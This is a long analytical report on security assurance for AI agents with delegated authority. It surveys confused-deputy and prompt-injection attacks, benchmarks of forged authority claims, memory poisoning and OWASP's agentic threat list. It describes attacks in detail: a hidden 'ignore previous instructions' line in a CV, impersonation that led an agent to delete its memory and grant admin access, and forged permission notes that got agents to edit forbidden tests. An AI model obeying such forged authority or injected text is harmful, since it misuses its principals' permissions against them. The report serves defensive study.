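# Security standards and assurance for AI agents, and the place of delegated-authority testing

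## AI agents, delegated authority and what assurance means

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, with some freedom over which steps to take. A chatbot can draft a reply to a supplier for a person to act on, while an agent can open the supplier's email, find the invoice and send the money. To do this, the agent needs permissions from the people and organisations it works for. Delegated authority means that someone lets the agent act in their place, within limits of scope, amount and time. Anyone who can impersonate that person to the agent can use this authority.

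Security groups, standards bodies and governments have published much material meant to make AI agents trustworthy, from lists of known attacks to binding law. Most of it deals with authority in some way, but that doesn't mean it would stop an agent from obeying a person who falsely claims the right to give orders. We need to define some terms before we can assess how much of it would.

### Agents and their principals

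The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the security guidance that American organisations use. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", the software that gives the model tools and lets it take a range of discretionary actions. Larger systems contain several sub-agents and software to coordinate them. An agent's actions are discretionary because it works out its next step from a goal and whatever it has just read. A payroll script also moves money, but it follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance.

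In American documents from late 2026, AI agents may appear as "SI agents". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), though it left existing legal definitions alone, as Dickey (2026) noted in *AI by any other name?*. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) defines "SI agents" in words close to those NIST used in January. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". In these documents, SI means all AI, whether or not it surpasses human abilities.

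A principal is a person, organisation or system on whose behalf an agent acts and whose instructions it may follow. Most agents have several. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, applying it to every party in a five-layer scheme. The top layer is the human user, the source of legitimate authority. Below the user are the organisation that configures and runs the agent, the main agent that plans the work, any sub-agents, and finally the tools and services that carry out each action. The narrower definition is more useful for questions about manipulation, because an email inbox has no authority to instruct an agent. The broader scheme does highlight that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to open and a place where strangers can leave text for it to read.

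### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication establishes who someone is, and authorization decides what they may do. A login can prove that the person at the keyboard is the finance chief, but whether the finance chief may approve a large payment alone depends on the company's rules. In delegation, a person who holds some authority lets someone or something else use part of it. That part should get smaller with each further delegation, so that an agent told to summarise a document does not pass on a right to edit it. Security researchers call this narrowing "attenuation".

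*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that outsiders, such as a bank or a shop, should be able to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action. In the paper's flight-booking example, the traveller could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and ask it to keep to a budget, but the budget would then hold only if the model followed the instructions. The booking service could instead store the card and enforce the same limit itself, and the limit would hold even if someone tricked the model.

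Surapani and colleagues turn the same idea into a general rule that the model proposes an action and separate software decides whether to allow it. That software needs definite terms to check the action against, but people rarely provide them when they delegate. For example, the instruction "Summarize and send the report" doesn't specify who may receive it, which version to send or when the permission ends. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes that each deployed agent have a written profile that sets out what it may do and is tied to the organisation's own delegation policy.

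### The accounts-payable example

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent may pay known suppliers up to $5,000 at a time, and payment software outside the model refuses larger sums and unfamiliar payees. Suppliers sometimes change banks, so the company also lets the agent update their bank details. The company and its finance chief are principals, but the suppliers, who write to the agent every day, are not.

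In case A, a false message says that the finance chief has approved a payment of $48,000 to a new account. In case B, another false message claims the same authority and asks for a payment of $4,800 to a known supplier, whose bank details it says have changed.

In case A, both the amount and the payee fall outside the agent's permissions, so the payment software will refuse the payment even if the model accepts the message as true. Case B is within the agent's permissions because the supplier is on the list, the sum is under the ceiling, and the agent is allowed to edit bank details. The only problem is that the message is false. The finance chief approved nothing, and the account belongs to a thief. Ten such payments would cost the company as much as the payment in case A would have.

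The company could narrow the agent's permissions by requiring a member of staff to telephone the supplier before any change of bank details. Case B would then fall outside those permissions too. This rule is sensible for bank details, but requiring a call before every action that someone might misuse would remove the discretion that made the agent worth having.

### The confused deputy

Computer security called this kind of weakness a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

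Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, Tymshare's programmers gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The same directory held the billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had the license. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

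No component broke its own rules. Hardy considered the obvious fixes and rejected each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL specifically, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would gain more. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew authority from both the customer who ran it and its own licence, and it could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a way for a program to "switch hats" between two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

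Hardy preferred to use a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Under that design, the customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing records has no capability for them to give, and cannot get the compiler to write to them just by naming the file.

The accounts-payable agent plays the same role as Hardy's compiler. Its permission to pay corresponds to the compiler's licence, and the author of the message in case B corresponds to the customer who knew a file name. The one difference is that the thief impersonates the finance chief, whereas Hardy's customer did not have to impersonate anyone. Bucci calls the modern form "confused deputy 2.0" in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. In this form, carefully worded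 input redirects an agent without breaking any access rule, so the agent uses valid authority to take an invalid action.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent treats them as orders. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate, who has no access to the system, steers the model by adding hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

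David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against equating prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which someone types a command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, whoever wrote each part. Developers can label untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight, and both make a successful attack less likely. David C doubts that anything will eliminate the problem, and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

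His advice is therefore to limit the damage with ordinary software. He passes on a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model handles text from some party, it should have no more privileges than that party has. This rule is hard to apply to the accounts-payable agent. If reading a supplier's email removed the agent's power to pay, it could not do its job of paying people who send it invoices. The company might split the work, so that one component reads the mail and files a request while another releases the money. The second component would then have to judge whether the request was genuine, as in case B.

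Prompt injection overlaps with authority-based manipulation, in which someone gets an agent to act by making a false, borrowed or inflated claim to the right to instruct it. The hidden line in the CV is prompt injection without any claim of authority. The message in case B can read like ordinary office mail, with nothing hidden, and is dangerous because its sender claims to speak for the finance chief. Someone typing straight into the agent's chat window could make the same claim without planting a document.

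### What kinds of framework exist, and whom they bind

People often call all the published material "standards", which blurs some large differences.

| Kind | What it contains | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat list | Known ways to attack a kind of system, often in rank order | Security communities such as OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project | Nobody |
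| Control catalogue | Safeguards ("controls") for organisations to select from, such as limits on access or the keeping of logs | Government agencies and standards bodies; NIST publishes a widely used one | US federal agencies, in NIST's case; others adopt it by choice or by contract |
| Technical protocol | Exact formats and messages that let separate systems work together | Engineering bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force | Nobody in law, though software that departs from it may fail to connect |
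| Management-system standard | Policies, roles and reviews by which an organisation runs an activity | International bodies; ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 for AI | Nobody, unless a contract or a law calls for it |
| Certificate | A statement that an organisation, product or person met a named standard | Certification bodies, many of them private companies | Only its holder, who must keep to the certifier's terms |
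| Law | Duties, with penalties for breach | Legislatures, and regulators acting under their powers; the EU's AI Act is an example | Everyone within its scope |

An overlay is a set of controls selected from a general catalogue and adapted for one kind of system. Conformity assessment is the formal check, by the maker or an outside body, that something meets a standard.

The boundaries are less firm in practice, because a law or a contract can make a voluntary document binding. Guidance can also influence organizations without binding them. The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are voluntary, and NIST (2026) has also described its planned guidelines on agent security as voluntary. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has written a framework for its own examiners, and a bank that ignores it can still expect examiners to ask about what it covers. The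 OCC (2026) suggests ranking agents by the consequences of failure and the power they hold, rather than by how advanced they are. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The accounts-payable agent therefore deserves attention under this ranking, even if its technology is simple.

### Assurance

NIST, adapting an international standard, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim has been or will be achieved. A safeguard can exist on paper, or even in working software, without anyone having good reason to rely on it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue in the table, therefore considers both the strength of a control's mechanism and its assurance, meaning how much confidence anyone can place in the control.

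In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide those grounds into three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. A claim needs evidence to justify confidence in it, and test results inform a decision only when they are tied to a claim. The researchers worry most about cases that have a claim and evidence but no sound argument connecting them, because these cases look like assurance.

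The company can easily produce evidence for the wrong claim by accident. Suppose it claims that its agent releases money only on the instruction of someone entitled to give it. As evidence, it sends the agent 500 forged requests for sums above $5,000, and the payment software refuses every one. These results support a different claim, that the agent cannot exceed its $5,000 ceiling. All 500 tests are versions of case A, and running more of them would still not test case B.

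Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One assumption is that evidence stays current. An agent that remembers past work may behave differently in June than it did in March, even though nobody has declared a change to it. Permissions also change. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) recommends tracking delegated authority in assurance arguments for agents, along with the evidence and assumptions. If the company raised the ceiling to $50,000, the amount in case A would no longer trigger a refusal, and the 500 old results would need to be reviewed again.

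This report uses "delegated-authority testing" as a descriptive label for evidence from tests of whether an agent acts on valid authority and declines to act on authority that is forged, expired, exceeded or wrongly passed on. No standard appears to have defined the phrase by December 2026. Bucci's threat model addresses a similar subject, but it catalogues failures and does not specify tests. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency does require government agencies to test, among other things, whether their AI agents stay within set constraints and access controls. The accounts-payable agent could pay the thief in case B and still meet that particular requirement, because it would have stayed within its constraints throughout.

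A test with only forged requests would not be fair either, because an agent could pass it by refusing every payment. The test also needs a genuine version of case B, in which the supplier has changed banks, the finance chief has approved the $4,800, and the agent should pay.

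## How false claims of authority get agents to act

The genuine and the false message in case B could match word for word. One is genuine because the finance chief approved the payment, and that approval happened outside the email. An agent that sees only the email cannot tell the two apart, however good its model is.

### Why text cannot prove rank

A model receives a single stream of text that includes its developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), records from memory and tool results, with markers showing where each part came from. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports that, in four models with public weights, a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could identify a passage's source with at least 97.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the markers. A model can therefore detect where a passage came from,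 but the marker doesn't show whether the passage is true. A supplier's email carries the same marker whether or not the sender's claim to speak for the finance chief is true, and the sender chooses every word of that claim.

Attackers can also imitate the markers. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) examines this in agents that use tools, where an attacker plants text in a tool's output and makes it look like a message from another role, such as the user. *SudoBench* (2026) measured how often agents follow a forged label over a real one. The software running each agent marked a document's sender as unauthenticated, but the document contained a forged label presenting the sender as an authenticated colleague. In a second version, the document falsely stated that the agent now had the permission it needed. Across ten models, agents followed the forged label in 8 of 150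 runs and the false permission in 17 of 150. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for nine of those 17. Six models followed neither, but each had only 15 runs of each kind, and no failures in 15 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%.

Most of these models usually follow the real label. This gives some protection against forged labels but none in case B, where the message is accurately labeled as an email from outside and the agent's job is to act on such emails.

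False claims of authority can fool people too. But *Accountable partial understanding* points out that organisations treat the manipulation of staff as an attack and train against it, whereas anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer how it interprets its task. Staff also tend to say when they are unsure, while a model's tone stays much the same whether or not it has good grounds for what it is doing.

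### A direct false claim of role

In the most direct form, a person who can already send the agent requests claims a role they do not hold, or says that someone in that role ordered the request. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, tested this on teams of four agents that worked in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. They added a line to each harmful request attributing it to an administrator or similar figure, and counted a success if the agents used the tool that the request called for. Each of ten models received 50 such requests in each team arrangement. In the three arrangements built with AutoGen, a framework for running several agents together, the average success rates were 78%, 80% and 82%, with individual models ranging from 40% to 98%. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems.

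The agents rarely refused. Where a lead agent handed out the work, they refused about 2% of the requests and tried to carry out another 20% but failed. Those failures lowered the success rate, but they don't show that the agents resisted.

Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the result largely to agents giving priority to people who seem to be in charge. That may be right, but the benchmark mainly compares different kinds of attack, and the agents may have been compliant enough to act without the administrator's name. Direct prompt injection, which tells agents to drop their earlier instructions and needs no claim of rank, averaged 68% in one of the same arrangements and about 80% in the other two.

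A permission check at the tool would have stopped the attack either way. If deleting records requires an administrator's login, claiming an administrator's authority in a message isn't enough to get them deleted.

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports what twenty AI researchers found when they spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break a group of agents in a live laboratory. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line on their own machines. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security advice to keep untrusted people out of an agent's channels. The researchers looked for single counterexamples and did not estimate failure rates, so each case shows that a failure can happen but not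 how often.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information, and Ash refused and referred the researcher to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris". In the same channel, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again. The researcher next opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There Ash accepted the name without checking the ID, deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and gave the researcher administrative access. This inconsistency is a good reason to have ordinary software compare the account's ID with the owner's before every privileged command.

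Other false claims failed. One agent dismissed more than 14 variations of fake system notices and text made to look like configuration commands. Two other agents received an email from someone claiming to be their owner, Andy, who said that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both disbelieved the email, and to make sure, they messaged the Discord account to ask whether its user was really Andy. He said he was. The agents reached the right conclusion, but their check was unreliable because an impostor would have given the same answer.

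### A claim planted in material the agent reads

A person with no access to an agent can leave a false claim of authority where the agent will find it. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, tested this on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, LinkedIn and Amazon. They gave agents 18 ordinary tasks, such as looking up a calendar entry. They planted messages in text that other users of the site could edit, urging the agent to click through to an outside site, and counted a click as a successful attack. Each message combined one of seven principles of human persuasion with one of five technical tricks for manipulating language models. The authority version presented the click as required by an administrator's policy.

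Across six models, agents clicked in 948 of 3,780 runs (25%). GPT-5 had the lowest rate, at 13%, and DeepSeek-R1 the highest, at 43%.

Each principle appeared in 540 runs. Appeals to authority succeeded in 130 of these (24%), almost exactly the overall average. Social proof, the suggestion that others have already done what is asked, succeeded in 32%, and appeals to a shared identity in 18%. Authority was the most successful principle against only two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B.

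Presentation mattered more than the choice of persuasion principle. When Korgul and colleagues ran the same task with matched messages on three models, the models clicked a button in 46% to 66% of runs and a text link in 6% to 9%. On one calendar task, rewording the message to mention the event the user had asked about raised the attack's average success rate from 3% to 19%. An attacker who knows roughly what an agent is doing may therefore gain more by making the message fit the task than by sounding important. Every message in TRAP used some form of persuasion, so the results don't show how well a plain message would have worked.

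The check should come after the agent reads something and before it acts on it. A browser that opens only the sites a task requires would block the click, whatever reason appeared on the page. For the accounts-payable agent, the equivalent check is the phone call before any change of bank details.

### A false approval stored in memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a note that records an approval can remain after its source has been forgotten. Surapani and colleagues describe a delayed attack in which untrusted text enters memory in one session and the agent treats it as established background in a later one. If that text records a false approval, the agent in the later session has a permission that no person gave. They cite work by Patlan and others showing that agents can be more vulnerable to entries planted in memory than to direct injection.

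In the *Agents of Chaos* exercise, a researcher persuaded Ash to co-write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in memory, but the document was on an outside website where the researcher could still edit it. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways, and a list of banned members. Ash removed people from the server and tried to manipulate another agent into shutting down. It refused about half the time at first, but the researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal and eventually got it to comply in every case. If Ash's memory had held a fixed copy approved by the owner instead of a link, the later edits would have had no effect.

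False approvals can also form without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) gave one model, the "writer", an organisation's history of approvals, changes and cancellations, and asked it to keep a summary in memory. A second model, the "executor", received only that summary and a request. A hidden ledger was used to determine from the full history whether the request was authorized.

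In one of their cases, an approver lets a buyer spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, an entry in the purchasing system lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The entry can't grant permission, but the writer copies that category into memory as if it were part of the approver's permission. When an order for $6,000 of reception refreshments arrives, the memory wrongly shows it as approved.

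In procurement, cybersecurity and finance tasks, seven writers created false approvals for up to 45.4% of unauthorized requests. Once a false approval was in memory, the executors acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Replacing only the faulty memory with a correct one removed almost all of the unauthorized actions, so the fault lay in the records and not in how the executors followed them.

Executors carried out 27.7% of unauthorized requests on average when writers updated a structured memory piece by piece, but only 0.8% when writers saw the full history at once. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three updates lowered the rate to 4.3%, though later updates could undo the benefit. In a smaller procurement test, the rate was 2.5% when a rebuild came last and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

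Telling the writer to record only permissions from an authorized approver helped in procurement and finance. In cybersecurity, however, it raised the rate of unauthorized actions from 10.5% to 20.4%, and the executors also carried out fewer of the legitimate requests. A more dependable check would look up the original approval at the moment of action and use the agent's summary only to find it.

### An approval relayed and inflated by another agent

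A false claim of authority can arise without anyone lying. If the finance chief writes "looks fine, but check the amount", an agent that handles the chief's mail might relay this to the accounts-payable agent as approval of the invoice, leaving out the condition.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a confused deputy problem between agents. It depends on the receiving agent assuming that another agent's request is already authorized, and developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them. Permissions can also change while a chain of agents is working, so a check at the start of the task may be out of date by the end. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for chains where each step is permitted but the result departs from what the person wanted.

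*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a paper about robots, describes two ways a person's consent can degrade. An agent may misunderstand what the previous agent meant, or circumstances may change after the person gives consent. The paper puts both into an equation, which is meant as notation for reasoning about the problem, not to be computed.

These are arguments about how relayed authority could fail, and few measurements exist. Ash did send other agents the link to its compromised constitution unprompted. In another case, a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency and told Ash to spread the news. Ash emailed it to its whole contact list, so the recipients got it from an agent they knew instead of a stranger.

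Some evidence points the other way. In *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026), teams of three agents repaired software while sharing a message board, and they typically checked each other's claims against the code before acting. However, Zhang planted no false permissions on those boards, and a claim about code is much easier to verify than a claim about what the finance chief said, because an agent can check only the first by looking in the repository.

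The receiving agent would need access to the original approval. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires this of systems with several agents, where cryptographic records should trace the authority for every step to a human's grant. In the invoice example, such a record would lead back to "check the amount".

### Deference to a higher-status agent

An agent may also defer to another because of its rank, even when the higher-ranking agent doesn't claim that a particular action has been approved. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) assigned models to 14 pairs of unequal roles, such as manager and employee, and had them talk. In one experiment, an agent made a request that models ought to refuse. All six models complied more often when the requester had the higher status, by 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points.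 GPT-5's compliance rate rose from 5.2% to 7.4%. Higher-status agents were also more persuasive in ordinary disagreements, by 1.6 to 6.4 points. In the Science News article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini said that the models copy the dynamics of the human conversations they learned from.

These gaps are small, and their cause is unclear because swapping the roles changed the responder's status along with the requester's. A model playing an employee may comply more with a manager because it defers to managers, or because it plays employees as more obliging whoever is asking. A model scored the responses, and human annotators agreed with its judgments on compliance in about 80% of cases.

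Instructing GPT-5 to show none of the effect cut its compliance to 0.3% or less at either status. The same instruction reduced compliance by only about a quarter in the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The agents in this study only talked and had no tools, and their ranks were real within the story. Kavathekar and colleagues tested something closer to an attack, in which a compromised agent tried to win over its teammates by persuasive language alone. The attack failed in every domain, model and arrangement. On present evidence, deference between agents is less useful to an attacker than a false claim about a specific approval. Deference is also easy to design around, because a system can look up what the sending agent's account may request and ignore any title in the message.

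### Real authority used outside its purpose

In the last form, every credential is valid, as the compiler's licence was at Tymshare.

Leong's experiments show how this differs from forgery. Leong gave an agent that could delete files a monitor that ran outside its model. The monitor accepted only signed records and allowed deletions only in folders covered by a digital permit, or token. It rejected all 750 records that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. Across 1,350 trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted, despite 83 attempts. Because these checks follow fixed rules, the results confirm that the monitor works as designed but do not measure how well it would withstand a determined attacker.

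Leong then tested a sender who held a valid token. In 31 of 42 trials, this sender got the agent to delete files within the token's scope. The deletions failed none of the monitor's checks, just as nothing in case B fails the payment software's checks.

Identity, signature and scope were all valid in those trials, so another check of the same kind would not have helped. A useful check would have to test the action against the purpose of the permission. The organisation could tie a token to a task, such as clearing temporary files from one project, or require a second person's approval for anything irreversible. Either measure reduces the agent's discretion, and someone has to state the purpose in advance precisely enough for software to test it.

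### Does the claim of authority do the work?

Agents are built to follow instructions, so an agent that obeys a false administrator might have obeyed anyone. In *Agents of Chaos*, for example, agents ran commands and moved files for people who were not their owners and claimed no rank. One agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 email records to one of these people, a researcher who had complained about a lost message and said that time was short. Leong found that all ten model endpoints (models accessed through a provider's service) carried out a casual request that gave a reason and claimed no authority.

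In the display-name case, Ash refused the researcher under one name and obeyed under another, which suggests that apparent authority mattered. But the name may not fully explain the difference, because the change of channel had also removed Ash's reasons for suspicion.

Running the same task with and without the claim gives better evidence. Leong did this with a memory record containing an instruction for an agent to delete files, comparing a version with a header claiming high authority to one with no header. The test was part of a wider sweep of 46 endpoints.

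Zhang's main experiment used seven software-repair tasks. Each contained a real bug and a faulty test that no correct repair could pass. The agents' instructions forbade them to edit the tests. In some runs, the first message included a forged note, supposedly from a human principal, permitting the edit. Some agents had a full set of command-line and editing tools, while others had a limited set with which editing took more work.

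| Study | Model and set-up | Forbidden or destructive act without the claim | With the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leong | GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% |
| Leong | GPT-5.1 | 36% | 100% |
| Leong | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 100% |
| Zhang | GPT-5.6 Sol, full tools | 0 of 5 runs | 2 of 7 runs |
| Zhang | GPT-5.6 Sol, limited tools | 0 of 11 runs | 0 of 11 runs |
| Zhang | Gemini 3.8 Flash, all set-ups | 0 of 10 runs | 1 of 14 runs |
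| Zhang | Claude Fable 5.1, all set-ups | 0 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 runs |

In Leong's comparison, the header clearly made a difference, but how much depended on the model. GPT-4.1-mini never deleted the files without the header, while Gemini 2.5 Pro usually did. Most of Gemini's 100% deletion rate with the header therefore reflects a readiness to act on whatever its memory contained.

Zhang's numbers are too small to support strong conclusions on their own. Even if the forged note had no effect on Sol, there would be about a one-in-three chance that both of Sol's edits fell in the seven runs with the note. Gemini made only one edit and reversed it on the next turn.

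The agents' deliberations are more informative than their actions. With full tools, Sol treated the forbidden edit as a real option in five of the seven runs with the forged note. It never did so in 18 runs without the note, including 13 in which it read that another agent had made the same edit. This difference would be very unlikely if the note had no effect, although Zhang classified the deliberations by hand. The comparison with the 13 runs is also slightly uneven, because the instructions warned against treating a peer's behaviour as permission but did not warn against treating notes from a principal that way.

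Fable rejected the forged note because the note's source could not override the standing rule. Zhang used two versions of the standing instructions. Under the stricter one, Gemini refused outright in seven of its nine runs with the note.

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that a claim of authority adds little when an agent has no reason to hesitate, because a casual request is enough. The claim also seems to add little when the action is firmly prohibited. Leong's agents largely stopped deleting files when their system prompt banned it, and few of Zhang's agents broke their prohibition. The claim seems to matter most between these extremes, when the agent may take the action but has some reason to hesitate. The accounts-payable agent is in that position whenever a supplier's bank details change. It is still unknown how much a false approval would influence it. Measuring that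 would require comparing the success rate for requests with a false approval to the rate for the same requests without one.

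## What the published threat lists say about authority

A team testing an agent can start from a threat list when deciding which attacks to try. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) presents a method that automatically derives attacks from a taxonomy of risks. One of those risks is "privilege escalation and confused deputy", in which someone tricks an agent into "performing actions beyond its intended scope". Attacks written to that description would resemble case A, where the amount and the payee are outside the agent's permissions, but would probably miss case B, where everything is within them.

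Much other work reuses the same categories. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) indexes 451 incidents by the entries in OWASP's list for agents. OWASP has also mapped its scoring system for agent risks onto AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, expects the taxonomy's index to help industry build "compliance-checking products". Organisations that wrote to NIST about securing agents cited frameworks including the OWASP lists and MITRE ATLAS, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). An attack that fits no category can therefore be missing from tests, incident counts and products.

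Categories can also be left out when one organization reproduces another's list. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a reference page in a governance framework for financial firms, lists six of OWASP's ten entries. It omits identity and privilege abuse, although FINOS may cover the subject elsewhere.

### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) published its list on 9 December 2025, after working with more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. This table paraphrases the descriptions of the ten entries in *Agentic Security* by the list's chair, Sotiropoulos (2026).

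| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text steers the agent towards someone else's aims |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent ends up with more authority than it should have |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside component, such as a tool or a model, is hostile or compromised |
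| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False material in memory steers later behaviour |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One error spreads through connected agents |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent's output too much |
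| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may hide it |

No entry is specifically about false claims of authority. Such a claim can fall under several entries, depending on how it reaches the agent and what the agent then does.

Most readers would probably classify the false email as goal hijack (ASI01). Sotiropoulos illustrates that entry with a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot. An email contains a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and when the user asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends them outside the organisation. That attack changes the agent's task from summarising to sending, whereas in case B the agent still updates bank details and pays suppliers, as the company wants. The registry's rule for ASI01 is broader and includes content that redirects an agent's "objective, decisions, or action path".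 Both cases meet that rule if the agent acts on the message.

Tool misuse (ASI02) describes the outcome of case B more exactly. Under the registry's rule, it applies when an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely "while remaining within its granted privileges", which excludes case A. But the entry isn't specifically about authority. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker gets an agent that can "clean old items" to treat valid records as old and delete them. Filing case B under ASI02 would record that the payment was within the agent's permissions but omit that nobody had approved it.

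#### Identity and privilege abuse

The published descriptions of ASI03 mostly concern real authority held by the wrong party, although its title suggests that it would also cover false claims of authority. In Sotiropoulos's example, a coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. The token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker then asks that agent to make a private repository public, and the token lets it do so. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the list (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), describes leaked credentials that let agents operate "far beyond their intended scope". In case B, no credential has leaked, and the agent has exactly the permissions the company meant to give it.

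Two works have turned ASI03 into rules for classifying what an agent did, and their rules would classify case B differently. Under the registry's rules, ASI03 applies when someone abuses delegation, credentials, authorization, identity or inherited privileges. Case B qualifies because the thief abuses the finance chief's identity.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) represents an agent's activity as a graph, which an auditor can follow backwards from a suspicious claim to its source and forwards to its effects. Its rule for ASI03 has three conditions:

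- The agent's reasoning contains an unverified claim that raises its privileges or bypasses a confirmation.
- The claim comes from forged context, poisoned memory or invalid delegation.
- The agent goes on to take "high-privilege actions" that violate its expected permission scope.

Case B meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the $4,800 payment is within scope. Case A would meet all three if the payment software failed to stop it. An auditor using this rule would trace the false message to its source but would not record an ASI03 violation.

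*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that OWASP's recommended safeguards include authorizing each action again and limiting permissions by task and time. The new authorization would stop case B only if it could expose the lie, as a call to the finance chief would. Software that only rechecked the agent's permissions would find them in order.

#### Memory and messages between agents

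ASI06 covers false approvals that an attacker plants in an agent's memory. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a security analysis of OpenClaw, distinguishes planted entries that change what an agent believes from those that change whom it trusts. In an example of the first kind, a made-up habit of giving refunds led an agent to treat a batch of unauthorized refunds as routine. In an example of the second, an attacker stored a web address in the owner's profile as the owner's backup location. When the owner later asked the agent to sync its settings to the backup, the agent uploaded credentials to the attacker. It still recognized that the credentials were sensitive, but it considered the destination authorized. An auditor can check a false refund history against outside records, but there is no outside log of whom the owner prefers to trust.

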